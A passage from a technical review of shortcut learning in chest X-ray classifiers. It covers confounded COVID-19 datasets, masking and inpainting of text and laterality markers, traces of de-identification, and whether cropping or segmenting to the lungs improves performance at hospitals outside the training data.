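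The external test set in this comparison, Dataset I, is itself almost completely confounded, so differences between the NIH and GitHub images could have raised or lowered any network's score. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) provide a cleaner comparison in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. They trained one network on 25,317 images from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital group, with positives and negatives from the same hospitals and months, and another on 29,986 images from COVIDx, a public dataset assembled for an early COVID-19 classifier. They then tested both on three collections that medical professionals had put together.

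| Training data | Internal AUC | University of Wisconsin | BIMCV (Spain) | MIDRC (several US institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The two training sets were similar in size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. The two studies are good evidence for matching the sources of positive and negative images, even if that makes the dataset much smaller.

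### Why removing one shortcut changed so little

The cropping result seems to conflict with the marker swap, because removing a marker that can change the odds a million-fold should make a difference. DeGrave and colleagues suggest that the images contain many redundant shortcuts, so a network that loses one can use the others. Their candidates are the size of the lungs in the frame, the position of the shoulder-blade shadows, the size of the heart, overall brightness and fine texture. They call this list conjectural, and they did not report whether a network could still tell the collections apart after the crop.

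A simple model shows how much redundancy could explain. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analysed a classifier that adds up evidence from one genuine sign and several shortcuts, each independent of the others for a given label. After training, each feature adds or subtracts the log odds that it agrees with the label. A hypothetical COVID-19 classifier might use a sign in the lungs that is right for 80% of patients, worth log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. It might also use three source features, such as the marker, the border and the sharpness, that each match the label in 95% of the training images, worth 2.94 apiece. At a new hospital, the lung sign works as well as before, while the source features are unrelated to the disease. The AUCs follow from counting pairs of patients:

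| Source features left in the images | Internal AUC | AUC at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.594 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.613 |
| 1 | 0.979 | 0.650 |
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Removing one of the three source features improves the external AUC by only 0.02, too little for a comparison of five runs to detect. Removing the last remaining one improves it by 0.15. Each remaining source feature outweighs the lung sign, so the lung sign determines the prediction only when the source features cancel out. The table resembles the actual results, in which cropping made no measurable difference and matching the data brought both the internal and external scores to about 0.8.

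Alavi proved that when the classifier in this model loses one shortcut, the contributions of the remaining features don't change, so the other shortcuts affect the score as before and the classifier doesn't switch to a new one. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that real networks may also learn new shortcuts, but the cropping result doesn't require this.

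Alavi also tested the idea on neural networks, using photographs of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label in 95% of the training images. The network was 99.2% accurate on ordinary test images and 0% accurate on the worst group of images with misleading shortcuts. When Alavi made all four shortcuts uninformative during training, accuracy in the worst group rose to 70.9%. Neutralizing only some of them lowered accuracy by an average of 32.7 percentage points on images where the neutralized shortcut had pointed to the right answer and another still misled the network, because the helpful shortcut no longer offset the misleading one. Removing markers from radiographs could similarly make a classifier worse for some patients even if it improves the worst case.

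Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, cropped chest radiographs to a box around the lungs to exclude the dates, letters and arrows near the corners. They trained a network to distinguish German COVID-19 images from NIH images of other pneumonias. It reached an AUC of 1.00 on new images from those two sources and 0.38 on images from others. An AUC below 0.5 suggests that the features it had learned were associated with the opposite class in the new sources. When the training images came from BIMCV-COVID-19+ and PadChest, the corresponding AUCs were 0.96 and 0.63. The cropped images still contained the lungs, so a loss of useful anatomy is unlikely to explain these gaps.

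Zhang and colleagues identified two features that remain after such cropping. They randomly divided 46,894 normal radiographs from MIMIC-CXR into two halves and changed the sharpness or contrast of one half. Since none of the images showed disease, a network trained to tell the halves apart could learn only that change. They then applied these networks to COVID-19 datasets. In COVIDx, the sharpness network separated positive from negative images with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast network did so with an AUC of 0.81. In the three better-matched collections, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. Zhang and colleagues did not show that the COVIDx classifier used either feature, but it could have detected both in any part of the image.

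Mixing sources causes the same problem in mammography. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) added positive cases from two other datasets to images from a Canadian screening programme, which still supplied all the negatives. They processed every image identically and removed the background, labels and markers, but a network could still identify the three datasets almost perfectly. Adding the outside cases lowered the AUC on the programme's own test images from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644, depending on which cases were used.

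Redundancy is therefore a well-supported but unproven explanation for the cropping result. No one has shown which features the COVID-19 networks used in the cropped images, and some markers may have remained inside the central 75% of each image.

### Shortcuts that survive an external test

A shortcut still helps a classifier on an external test if the network can recognise the feature at the new hospital and the feature is related to the disease in the same direction there. Networks usually can't recognise text markers at a new hospital because the marker style changes, but they can easily recognise the patient's sex and whether the view is AP or PA. When DeGrave and colleagues retrained their networks to predict these two properties, the AUC was at least 0.949 on the other dataset.

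The view fails the second condition. In Dataset II, 58.1% of the images in the positive collection were AP, compared with 4.7% in the negative one. In Dataset I, AP images were less common in the positive collection (26.0%) than in the negative one (40.0%). A classifier that called every AP image positive would score 0.77 on Dataset II and 0.43 on Dataset I, by the formula for ranking by source, so relying on the view would produce a generalization gap.

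Sex meets both conditions, since the positive collection contained fewer women than the negative one in both datasets. The difference was less than eight percentage points in each, so ranking men above women would score only about 0.54. Shoulder position also differed in the same direction in both datasets and might contribute more, but the team did not measure how much.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from detecting the disease. They reason that about half of the performance was lost at new hospitals, and that shortcuts that also worked there account for part of what remained. This is plausible, but it assumes that shortcuts caused the entire loss, and differences between the patients could have caused some of it.

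Ben Ahmed and colleagues suspected that shortcuts had carried over in their study too. Their network trained on Spanish COVID-19 images correctly classified 88% of images from a hospital in Arkansas, compared with 68% for the one trained on German images. But the Arkansas collection contained only COVID-19 patients, so a network that labeled more images positive would also have scored higher.

DeGrave told the Allen School that the audited models were probably used rarely or never in clinical care. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether doctors used it for patients or only for research. Researchers still train models on combined public collections. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* (Masoomi, Al-Kandari and colleagues, 2026) combined four collections, including the NIH archive and the GitHub COVID collection, to distinguish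 normal images, COVID-19 and other viral pneumonias. Accuracy was 96.8% on held-out public images and 93.7% on 320 images from Adan Hospital in Kuwait and its affiliated primary care centres.

The small drop is encouraging, because markers and file formats typical of the public collections should be of little use in Kuwait. But the researchers excluded unclear diagnoses, which makes the task easier. If the healthy patients came mainly from the primary care centres and the sick ones from the hospital, differences in equipment or positioning could also have helped the classifier. Masoomi and colleagues did not test images with the markers, borders and area outside the lungs removed, and leave this to future work.

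## Masking and filling in text and laterality markers

Swapping a single laterality marker changed a COVID-19 classifier's odds about a million-fold, so an obvious fix is to remove markers and text before training. A program finds the writing in each image and fills the region containing it with a constant value (masking) or with plausible image content (inpainting). Developers then retrain the classifier on the cleaned images. A hospital that uses the classifier has to clean its own images in the same way, because otherwise they will differ from the training images.

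### Finding the writing

The simplest approach is to blank fixed rectangles. Mesterhazy, Olson and Datta (2020), in *High performance on-demand de-identification of a petabyte-scale medical imaging data lake*, describe how Stanford's hospital system hides patient details this way. The program sorts images by the make, model and resolution of the machine and blackens the rectangles where that kind of machine puts text. Each combination needs its own rule, and General Electric's ultrasound machines alone needed 151. Text outside the rectangles stays in the image, so the program rejects digitised film, where a sticker or handwritten note can be anywhere. Fixed rectangles can also miss lead letters, because radiographers place them by hand.

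Optical character recognition (OCR), the technique for reading scanned documents, can find text anywhere in an image. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*, used it to remove patient details from the Boston dataset. Their program converts each radiograph to pure black and white before reading it, using three cut-offs. One depends on the brightest pixel, one on the darkest, and one is a fixed grey that the X-ray machines often use for text. Using several cut-offs helps it find dark letters on a light background, which a search for bright letters alone would miss. Faint text is harder to find because it can disappear at every cut-off if its grey is close to that of its surroundings. People overlook it too. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* describes the date and time on chest X-rays as very hard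 to see and easy to miss in a manual check.

OCR results vary widely. Kline, Gaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Redaction to Restoration*, added invented patient details to 29,876 scans of several kinds and compared their program's masks with the true text areas. Recall was 0.939 and precision 0.854, so the masks missed about 6% of the text, and about 15% of what they covered was not text. The *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (2025) gave ten teams a dataset with only 15 items of burned-in patient text to hide. Four teams made no errors on these items, while three made errors on more than half. Six teams also altered images they should have left unchanged, and only one team made neither kind of error.

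One program in the challenge removed the word "SEMI-UPRIGHT" because it misclassified the word as a patient detail. This was an error under the challenge's rules, but a developer worried about shortcuts would want the word removed. Privacy software is designed to remove patient details, not every marking a classifier could use as a shortcut, so its scores are a poor measure of how well it removes hospital tokens.

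*Image deidentification in the XNAT ecosystem* (2025) calls better removal of burned-in patient details the most pressing open problem in its field, and names developers' shortage of real examples as an important obstacle. Tesseract, the OCR program used to clean up MIMIC-CXR, was not reliable enough for *A pediatric wrist trauma X-ray dataset (GRAZPEDWRI-DX) for machine learning*, so the researchers checked every image themselves and blacked out text in 97 of them.

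OCR is poorly suited to reading lead markers. A marker may be a single letter, and radiographers fairly often place it rotated or back to front. It may also overlap the shoulder or upper arm, where bone and soft tissue are bright too. Kline and colleagues note that text over anatomy is generally harder to recognise.

A network trained specifically on markers does better. Filice and Frantz drew boxes around the lead letters in limb radiographs and trained a detector on 1,018 of these images, at 1,200 × 1,200 pixels. In 292 new images, it found 289 of 290 markers and raised one false alarm. Some of their models' mistakes seemed to come from radiographers' initials that included an L or R, and from metal implants about as bright as lead. Filice and Frantz had not yet tested their detector on chest films, which can contain pacemakers, electrode cables and necklaces.

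Their detector also detects only the letters L and R, so it would need OCR alongside it to catch "PORTABLE". They did not expect it to find barely visible markers. Their classifier had recognized two such fragments, so a piece of lead at the edge of the image can still be informative to a classifier when a detector misses it.

### Filling the region

The quickest fill is black (a pixel value of 0). It blends in where the marker was on the black border, but over a shoulder it leaves a sharp rectangle. Blurring makes the letter illegible, but it leaves a bright smudge of about the same size in the same place. Kline and colleagues add that software may be able to reverse a blur.

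Inpainting tries to leave no visible gap. One of the methods that Kline and colleagues tested, Telea's algorithm, starts at the edge of the hole and works inward. It gives each missing pixel *p* a weighted average of the pixels *q* within a radius of 3 that are original or already filled:

*I*(*p*) = Σ *w*(*p*, *q*) *I*(*q*) / Σ *w*(*p*, *q*)

Nearby pixels get larger weights *w*. Averaging cancels part of the random noise that every radiograph contains. For example, the mean of nine equally weighted pixels with independent noise has a third of the noise of one pixel. The patch is therefore smoother than its surroundings, and convolutional networks detect differences in texture well.

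Kline and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator that fills the masked area with noise and removes the noise step by step until the content fits the rest of the image. They did not train it further on medical images. Afterwards they copied back every original pixel outside the masked area, so only that area could change.

To check for damage, they took a network trained on the original scans to distinguish X-rays, CT, MRI and ultrasound, and tested it on the filled ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.998 or 0.999 with every filling method. Because this task is easy, the test can't show how filling affects a faint sign of pneumonia.

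A plausible fill can also hide disease. *Chest X-ray Inpainting with Deep Generative Models* (2018) trained its generators on 59,481 NIH images with no labelled abnormality so that they would fill gaps with healthy-looking tissue. If a marker lies over the lung, or the detector mistakes part of the lung for a marker, such a generator could replace diseased tissue with healthy-looking lung.

### When the mask becomes a hospital token

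Suppose a cleaning program covers dates with a black box. Hospital A's machines write the date on most films and Hospital B's rarely do, so the box appears on 90% of A's images and 10% of B's. Guessing A when there is a box and B when there isn't would identify the hospital correctly 90% of the time, even though the dates are unreadable.

In the earlier example, 36% of A's 1,000 images and 4% of B's showed pneumonia. Boxes would appear on 328 of the 400 positive images (82%) and 672 of the 1,600 negative ones (42%). A network that diagnosed pneumonia only by looking for boxes would have an AUC of ½ + (0.82 − 0.42)/2 = 0.70, compared with 0.75 for one that used the original letters. Masking would therefore remove only a fifth of the letters' advantage over guessing.

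Missed markers may matter less than differences in masking between hospitals. If a detector missed the letters on a random 3% of images at both hospitals, and the fill was otherwise undetectable, a model could use the remaining letters to identify the hospital with an AUC of only about 0.51. Comparing the number of masked boxes per hospital may reveal a larger problem than counting missed letters.

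One remedy is to put identical boxes in the same places on every image, so the classifier can't use the boxes to tell the hospitals apart. But the boxes must be large enough to cover every marker at every hospital, so they hide more of the body, and any letter outside them remains visible.

Another remedy is to add random boxes to images that have none. If developers do this for a share *r* of the unboxed images at both hospitals, the accuracy of the box rule falls to 0.9 − 0.4*r*. The rule is still 70% accurate when half of the unboxed images get boxes, and its accuracy falls to 50% only when every image has a box (*r* = 1). The added boxes must also match the real ones in size and position, or the network can learn which boxes are real.

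Inpainting covers less anatomy than large fixed boxes and leaves no black rectangle, but in the example, 90% of A's images would still contain an artificial patch, compared with 10% of B's. Kline and colleagues warn that de-identification artifacts can bias what a network learns. Inpainting similar regions in images without text would even out these artifacts between A and B, provided that the added patches match those covering text as closely as the random boxes need to match the real ones.

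Masking the same boxes in every image is safest when all the markers lie in areas that the diagnosis doesn't need, because it doesn't depend on a detector or a convincing fill. Inpainting is more attractive when markers overlap the shoulders or lungs, and ideally images that had no marker get the same treatment.

### Traces of privacy scrubbing

Images in a public dataset may already have black boxes over some of their text. In MIMIC-CXR, Johnson and colleagues blackened only text that their program flagged as a possible patient detail, and kept information such as image orientation. The X-ray machine writes the text, so the presence and position of a box can depend on the machine.

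Two people then checked each of 6,900 radiographs and found no remaining patient details. The reviewers most often asked for a second opinion on text such as "MICU", for medical intensive care unit, and technical notes such as "prt rr slot 11". The clean-up removed names and dates, which carry little information about the lungs, but left the name of a ward for very sick patients in at least some images. A classifier could use that name as a shortcut even if it were trained only on images from this hospital.

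Johnson and colleagues recorded the coordinates of every black box in the DICOM files. They also set "Burned In Annotation" to YES whenever the program detected any text, which is broader than the DICOM standard's definition. Both fields make it easier to check whether boxes and text occur more often with some diagnoses than with others.

Other programs also leave boxes selectively. *Deep classification algorithm for De-identification of DICOM medical images* (2025) compares the text it finds in the pixels with sensitive values from the data fields, and blackens it if the similarity exceeds 49%. At Stanford, boxes on X-rays are rare. In a trial on 100,000 X-ray studies, Mesterhazy and colleagues blanked part of 3,662 images and passed 212,882 without blanking. A classifier would gain little overall by using boxes that appear on fewer than 2% of the images, though it could still be wrong about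 the patients whose images have them.

These differences are more useful to a network when datasets are pooled. *VinDr-CXR*'s publishers removed all text from this public collection of chest radiographs and checked the result by hand. If a developer combines it with MIMIC-CXR, any typed word or privacy box shows that an image came from MIMIC-CXR. The wrist dataset's publishers masked the radiographers' abbreviations, which they say other public datasets leave visible.

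Johnson and colleagues replaced patient details in the radiologists' reports with three underscores. Dutt (2025), in *The Devil is in the Prompts*, found that these markers contributed more than any other piece of text to the memorization of training images by X-ray generators. The finding concerns written prompts, not black boxes on images, but it shows that traces left by de-identification can strongly influence a network.

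### POTHER: small patches and a vote

Developers can show the network pieces of the image too small and too central to contain a marker, instead of finding and filling each one. Szczepański, Sitek and colleagues (2022), in *POTHER*, tried this on COVIDx, whose 13,970 images included only 353 of COVID-19. The main misleading features they identified in the dataset were heart monitor cables (ECG leads), laterality markers and hospital markings. COVID-Net's developers had cropped the top 8% of each image to remove text, but some text was too close to the lungs to crop out.

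POTHER resizes each radiograph to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and estimates the outline of the lungs. It shrinks this outline to 90% and picks random points inside it as the centres of 80 × 80 pixel patches, each about 0.6% of the image. The network learns to classify each patch as normal, pneumonia or COVID-19, and to mark which pixels in the patch are lung. This second task is meant to teach the network what lung tissue looks like without blacking out the surroundings. For a new patient, POTHER classifies many patches and takes the most common answer as the diagnosis.

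In the heatmaps, a network trained on whole images responded to markers and cables. An earlier patch method, which blacked out everything except the lungs before taking patches, avoided the text but seemed to use the sharp edge of the black area. POTHER mostly responded to lung tissue in its patches. Near a cable in one image, the predictions for three of nine patches changed, but the majority vote followed the other six.

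The test set contained 100 images of each class:

| Method | Accuracy | COVID-19 images recognised | Pneumonia images recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, top 8% cropped | 90.6% | 83.0% | 92.0% |
| COVID-Net | 93.3% | 91.0% | 94.0% |
| Earlier patch method | 88.6% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| POTHER | 90.3% | 95.0% | 78.0% |

POTHER recognised the most COVID-19 images and never gave that label to any other image. It missed 22 of the 100 pneumonia images. Since it called none of them COVID-19, it must have called all 22 normal, which is a serious error for a diagnostic tool.

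Voting can overcome a cable that affects a few patches, but not a shortcut present in all of them. Zhang and colleagues had shown that sharpness or contrast alone could separate COVIDx's positive and negative images fairly well. Szczepański and colleagues adjusted the contrast of their images and randomly sharpened some during training, which may have weakened these cues. But they tested only on COVIDx, so their scores don't measure how POTHER would perform at a new hospital.

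### A quality-control pipeline tested on data from 39 centres

In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) combined text removal with other checks in a free program called AutoQC. They collected 65,149 radiographs from 39 centres in seven countries and used one image per patient, 21,862 in all. They developed the program on British and Spanish datasets and tested it on three others.

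AutoQC converts the stored pixel values to standard greys, inpaints text and annotations, corrects rotation and crops borders. It also identifies the view and flags images with unusual proportions or poor quality. It produces a report that compares its results with the DICOM fields, so that a radiologist can review the doubtful cases. The comparison is useful because the fields are often incomplete. The series description gave the view for only 56.5% of images, and relying on it would have mislabelled a side view as a frontal one in 2.9% of those.

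The program removed all annotations from 88.5% of the test images, some from 2.3% and none from 0.4%. The remaining 8.9% had no annotations. About 3% of the annotated images therefore still had at least some annotations afterwards, which is a good result given that the test hospitals had supplied no development data. In 0.47% of images, the program misidentified jewellery or metal on clothing as an annotation and painted over part of the lung.

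Other checks were less reliable. The quality score detected only 34.0% of poor images because it did not detect scratches or missing pixels. When Selby and colleagues excluded images with those defects, it detected all the remaining poor images.

### Accuracy before and after removal

Selby and colleagues also compared networks trained on the original radiographs, on images with black boxes over the text, and on inpainted images. The networks had to identify frontal views as AP or PA, and the text on a radiograph often includes that label. The network trained on original images was significantly less accurate on test images with the text removed. The networks trained without text did well whether the test images had black boxes or inpainting. The heatmaps of the network trained on inpainted images overlapped least with the places where annotations had been.

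This supports retraining as well as masking, since removing text only at the time of use worsened the performance of a network that had learned to rely on it. It also suggests the choice of fill matters little for this task. But the study did not test disease detection, where the text is a less direct clue and altering part of the lung image could matter more.

*Equine radiograph classification using deep convolutional neural networks* (2022) offers weaker evidence from radiographs of horses' legs. The researchers had removed text from 28.3% of the images, and their network made fewer mistakes on those images when classifying body part, view and side. They did not compare the same images before and after redaction, so other differences between the redacted and unredacted images could explain the result.

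Few studies measure how text removal or inpainting affects a disease classifier's accuracy at a hospital it has not seen. *RoentMod* (2025) tested a related idea, training classifiers on real chest radiographs together with copies in which an image generator had changed the findings. These classifiers distinguished diseases better on external data from PadChest and CheXpert, but the generator edited signs of disease and not markers, so the improvement can't be credited to removing text. The cropping experiment by DeGrave and colleagues tested text removal more directly and found no significant improvement on outside data.

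## Cutting the image down to the lungs

Finding and filling every marker requires a detector that misses none. Lung segmentation avoids this search. A program marks which pixels belong to the lungs, and the developer removes the rest, including letters, typed words, borders and shoulders.

The area outside the lungs contains a lot of information about where an image came from. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* (Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli, 2024) cites a study that identified source datasets accurately from images with the lungs removed. But cropping to the lungs may not remove all of this information, because the lungs went through the same scanner and software as the rest of the image. It also removes some signs of disease, which lie outside the lung outline.

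### Drawing the outline

Most studies outline the lungs with a U-Net, a network that labels each pixel of an image. Its first half works like an ordinary classifier. Convolutions pick out patterns, and the network repeatedly halves the width and height of the result. The coarse summary that remains is enough to distinguish a lung from a gas bubble in the stomach, but it no longer shows exactly where the lung's edge runs. The second half enlarges this summary in steps, and at each step it also receives the first half's output of the same size, which restores the fine detail. The last layer gives every pixel a probability of being lung, and a cut-off, usually 0.5, turns the probabilities into a mask of ones and zeros.

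Training a U-Net requires images with correct outlines, which are slow to draw. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, had outlines for only some of their radiographs. They trained on those, let the network outline the rest, redrew the failures by hand and repeated the process until the results satisfied them. To score the network they used the Dice coefficient,

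Dice = 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

where *A* is the set of pixels the network calls lung and *B* is the set in the reference outline. Theirs was 0.982. If both sets contain 100,000 pixels, this means that 98,200 coincide, while the network misses 1,800 lung pixels and includes 1,800 that are not lung.

Raw masks need cleaning up because a U-Net may mark a third "lung", leave a hole in one, or join the two. *Deep learning for understanding multilabel imbalanced Chest X-ray datasets* (2022) describes a program that fills the holes, deletes surplus regions below a set size and separates joined lungs. Teixeira's team used two simpler operations, opening and dilation. Opening removes a few pixels from every edge and then adds them back, which deletes small specks but keeps large regions. Dilation then expands the mask by a few pixels and smooths its edge.

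Metal and cables make it harder to isolate the lungs. *Predicting Clinical Outcomes in COVID-19 using Radiomics and Deep Learning* (2020) trained one U-Net to find the lungs and another to find electrode cables, pacemakers and other objects, using 100 hand-outlined radiographs. The researchers then reviewed the masks for the other 611 images and corrected the errors. Such a review would be impractical for a hospital that runs a classifier on every chest film.

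### Masking and cropping

Developers use the finished outline in two ways. Lung masking usually blackens every pixel outside the outline. Cropping uses the outline only to place a rectangle around both lungs and keeps everything inside the rectangle, including the heart, the spine, part of the diaphragm, any cables across the chest, and any letter close enough to the lungs.

Either way, the program usually enlarges the remaining area to fill the frame. This makes lung size more uniform across images, removing one of the shortcuts that DeGrave and colleagues suspected in their COVID-19 networks. Resizing a non-square crop to a square input stretches the image. *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images* (2020), which runs separate experiments on full, cropped and masked images, avoids this by cropping to a square whose side matches the longer dimension.

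Cropping to a box around the lungs leaves some of the surrounding area in the image, where a network can misuse it. Bassi and colleagues cite a review which concluded that networks given such crops, like those given the whole radiograph, tend to focus strongly on areas outside the lungs. Masking removes those areas but adds a sharp artificial edge. A network can also use the shape of this edge, which depends on how deeply the patient breathed in and how the patient was positioned. If the U-Net makes characteristic mistakes on one hospital's images, those mistakes can work as a hospital token, just as unevenly distributed black boxes can.

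### COVID-19 images from eight sources

Teixeira and colleagues tested how much segmentation changes a COVID-19 classifier. They assembled images from eight sources in three classes: COVID-19, pneumonia from other known causes, and normal lungs. Including other pneumonias made the task harder, since lungs with COVID-19 differ considerably from healthy ones. They masked everything outside the lungs, cropped to what was left and resized it to 300 × 300 pixels. They then trained three standard networks on the full images and again on the segmented ones.

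The best F1 score for COVID-19 fell from 0.94 on full images to 0.83 on segmented ones. The team also made heatmaps with LIME, which finds patches of the image that raise the probability of the predicted class, and Grad-CAM, which traces the prediction back to regions of the last convolutional layer. The heatmaps highlighted the corners in full images and the lungs in segmented ones. Some of this shift is automatic, because the blacked-out corners give a network little to respond to. The heatmaps show that the networks had stopped using the corners, but not whether they had learned what COVID-19 looks like.

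In a harder test, the team trained a model to detect COVID-19 on images from one database and tested it on images from another. With segmented images, the F1 score was 0.74 and the AUC 0.9. They also trained networks to identify an image's source, first from full images and then from segmented ones, and concluded that a strong source bias remains after segmentation. Dack and Dai, who also cropped to the lungs, studied source identification on four large datasets, and their results support the same conclusion.

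### Whether a lower internal score is a loss

Teixeira and colleagues regard the scores on segmented images as more realistic. The score may have fallen from 0.94 to 0.83 because the mask removed shortcuts that had inflated it. But the mask may also have removed real signs of disease, or the U-Net may have drawn some outlines badly.

An internal test can't separate these explanations, because shortcuts and real signs both raise the internal score. Testing on images from other hospitals can help. Removing a shortcut that works only at the training hospitals should leave the external score unchanged or raise it, while removing real signs should lower it.

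Three studies make this comparison for COVID-19, and one also makes it for tuberculosis. Bassi and Attux (2021), in *COVID-19 detection using chest X-rays*, placed a U-Net in front of a classifier and tested it on images from other places. Bassi and colleagues later did the same with a different classifier. In their tuberculosis data, all the positives came from a collection of tuberculosis patients and all the healthy images came from CheXpert, which is the worst case of confounding. Freire, Leão and colleagues, in *Generalizability of CNN on Predicting COVID-19 from Chest X-ray Images*, trained three networks to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. Their internal results come from training on a mixture of four collections, and their external results from training on two collections and testing on the other two. The table gives the average accuracy of the three networks.

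| Study | Measure | Internal, full image | Internal, lungs only | External, full image | External, lungs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bassi and Attux, COVID-19 | AUC | – | – | 0.906 | 0.917 |
| Bassi and colleagues, COVID-19 | F1 | – | – | 0.546 | 0.645 |
| Bassi and colleagues, tuberculosis | F1 | above 0.985 | 0.955 | 0.566 | 0.576 |
| Freire and colleagues, COVID-19 | Accuracy | 93.3% | 90.0% | 37.7% | 37.5% |

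Segmentation lowered both internal scores in the table, but none of the external scores fell by more than a fraction of a percentage point. For tuberculosis, the external AUC rose from 0.576 to 0.667. Evidently, little of the lost internal performance had carried over to other hospitals. For datasets this badly confounded, the drop in internal scores mostly reflects a more accurate measurement.

Even so, a tuberculosis classifier with an AUC of 0.667 is of little use. In the COVID-19 test by Bassi and colleagues, the network trained on full images mistook 608 of 1,295 other pneumonias for COVID-19, and the one trained on segmented images still mistook 420.

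Freire and colleagues found external accuracies close to the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. They blame inaccurate lung outlines and show an example of a failed outline. Age probably contributed too, because one of their four collections consists of children aged one to five. When the networks were trained on that collection, all the normal and pneumonia images came from small children, while almost all the COVID-19 images came from adults. A network that learned to classify every adult as having COVID-19 would then fail on adults with other pneumonias or healthy lungs. Perfect outlines would not have prevented this, because children's lungs would still look different from adults' lungs.

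Masking keeps a classifier from relying on marks outside the lungs. When Bassi and colleagues added shapes there that indicated the class, their segmented COVID-19 network scored about 0.62 whether the shapes in the test images were helpful, missing or misleading. A hospital using such a network must also segment its own images. Without the U-Net segmentation step, the F1 score of the network trained on segmented images fell from 0.645 to 0.217 on the external COVID-19 test.

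The same team avoided this dependence with ISNet, which uses lung masks only during training. For each training image, the program calculates how much every pixel contributed to the prediction and adds a penalty to the loss for contributions from outside the lungs, whether they raised or lowered the score. The network receives the whole image but learns to ignore the background. It reached an external F1 score of 0.773 for COVID-19 and an external AUC of 0.809 for tuberculosis, well above the segmented networks on both tasks. It mistook only four of the 1,295 other pneumonias for COVID-19. It likely benefits from having no artificial edge in its input and no badly drawn outline that could remove part of a new patient's lung.

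### Cropping after removing other confounders

Ben Ahmed and colleagues cropped to the lungs only after removing as many other confounders as they could. They excluded images copied from journal articles and the children's radiographs that many COVID-19 studies had used as negatives. They used only frontal views and one examination per patient, and compared COVID-19 with other pneumonias, which are harder to distinguish from COVID-19 than healthy lungs are.

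A U-Net then drew a 256 × 256 pixel mask. The program scaled the mask up to the size of the original image and used it to place the box. It discarded an image if the mask was blank or the box was less than half the size of the original, which caught some of the failed crops.

The team first trained on a mixture of sources and got an AUC of 0.997 on new images from the same sources. They found this suspicious, because even expert radiologists have difficulty diagnosing COVID-19 from a chest radiograph alone. That led them to the tests with one source per class, in which the AUC fell sharply on unseen sources. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, the preprint of the study, give the number of images in each test:

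| COVID-19 images | Other pneumonia | AUC, sources seen in training | AUC, unseen sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannover, Germany | NIH | 1.00 (30 images) | 0.38 (947 images) |
| BIMCV-COVID-19+, Spain | PadChest, Spain | 0.96 (97 images) | 0.63 (849 images) |

The perfect score comes from only 10 COVID-19 images and 20 of other pneumonias, so the true figure could be somewhat lower, but the gap is far too large for the small sample to explain. The two Spanish collections have more in common, which may be why the second network did better elsewhere.

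Ben Ahmed and colleagues also tried to adapt a trained network to new sources by training it further on 80 COVID-19 images from Spain and 80 pneumonia images from CheXpert. Accuracy rose from 51% to 98% on the Spanish images and from 12% to 94% on the CheXpert images. They suggest that the extra training helped the network ignore features of the source. But all the new COVID-19 images came from Spain and all the new pneumonia images came from CheXpert, so the network could have reached the same accuracy by learning to tell the two sources apart, and heatmaps did not show which explanation was correct.

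The team lists several differences that cropping does not remove. The collections had been processed differently before publication, and some of that processing was undocumented. Very ill patients lie down for the X-ray, while others stand. A hospital may also reserve one machine for its COVID-19 ward, and a network can then predict the diagnosis by recognising the machine.

Some shortcuts lie within the lungs, such as the chest tube in a patient with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a finding by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that a network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.940 on images with such tubes and 0.770 on images without. Much of a tube can lie inside the lung outline, so neither masking nor cropping reliably removes it.

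### Disease outside the outline

Lung outlines usually follow the dark areas of the radiograph, but the lungs extend beyond them. Part of the left lung lies behind the heart, and the lowest parts of both lungs lie behind the top of the diaphragm. *Predicting Clinical Outcomes in COVID-19 using Radiomics and Deep Learning* used masks that left out the heart shadow. Such masks hide any pneumonia behind the heart and remove most of the heart's outline, which doctors use to judge whether the heart is enlarged.

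Cropping to the lungs can just as easily remove signs of disease in the pleura, the double membrane around the lungs. In an upright patient, fluid between its layers sinks to the bottom of the chest and makes the lower corner of the lung look white. A U-Net that has learned to identify lungs as dark regions may draw its outline above the fluid. A pneumothorax may appear as a narrow strip of air between the lung and the chest wall, where a tight outline cuts. *Deep learning for understanding multilabel imbalanced Chest X-ray datasets* adds the area below the lungs back to the mask because it may contain signs of disease.

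A high average Dice coefficient gives little protection against such errors, because the 1,800 missing pixels in the earlier example could all lie in the corner that contains the fluid.

Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) measured what a wider margin is worth. They used MedSAM, a general segmentation model trained on about 1.6 million medical images with outlines, and adapted it to lungs with chest radiographs from Airlangga University Hospital. They applied it to 10,486 NIH images, shaved 5 pixels off each mask to remove specks, and then grew it by 15 pixels for a tight mask or 50 for a loose one. They trained two networks on each version of the images and repeated everything with five random splits. For the better network, a ResNet-50, the average AUCs were:

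| Finding | Full image | Tight mask | Loose mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.916 | 0.906 | 0.912 |
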